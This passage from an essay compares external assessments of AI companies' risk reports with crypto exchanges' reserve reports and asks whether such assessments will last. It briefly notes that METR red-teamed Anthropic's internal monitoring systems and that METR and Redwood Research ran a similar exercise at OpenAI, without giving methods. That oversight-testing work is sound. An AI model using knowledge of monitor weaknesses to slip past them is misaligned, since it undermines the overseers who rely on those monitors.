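Something similar may already be happening at Anthropic. It published risk reports in February and August 2026, and METR produced five reviews of its risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he was sceptical at first but now thinks he was wrong, because the company disclosed alarming things it didn't have to. His praise depends on the assumption that Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst, which outside assessors are there partly to test.

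The assessors have also found things to fix. According to METR's list of updates, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses, which METR published in March 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, did the same at OpenAI in a joint exercise in October. If such work prevents an embarrassing accident, the company has a reason to continue it even without public attention. An exchange benefits less in this way from a routine reserve report, since it should already know how many coins it has.

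Money may also help. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. This isn't binding, but it covers a much longer period than the exchanges' promises of a report within a month.

The reasons exchanges kept publishing reports are less encouraging for deep assessments. Exchanges could automate their reports, so each new one probably took little work. Apollo Research's pilot needs six people for four months, and the next assessment may take just as much work. Exchanges kept publishing the automated reports but mostly failed to deliver the full audits they had promised. AI companies could likewise keep publishing long risk reports while gradually showing assessors less.

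A public schedule would make such a retreat easier to notice. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessors work inside AI companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Punctuality alone would be a poor measure of the assessors' work, since an exchange can score well in CryptoQuant's rankings with frequent reports that leave out its debts. But anyone keeping count would notice a missed quarterly report, whereas Crypto.com's missing reports took almost four years to become news.
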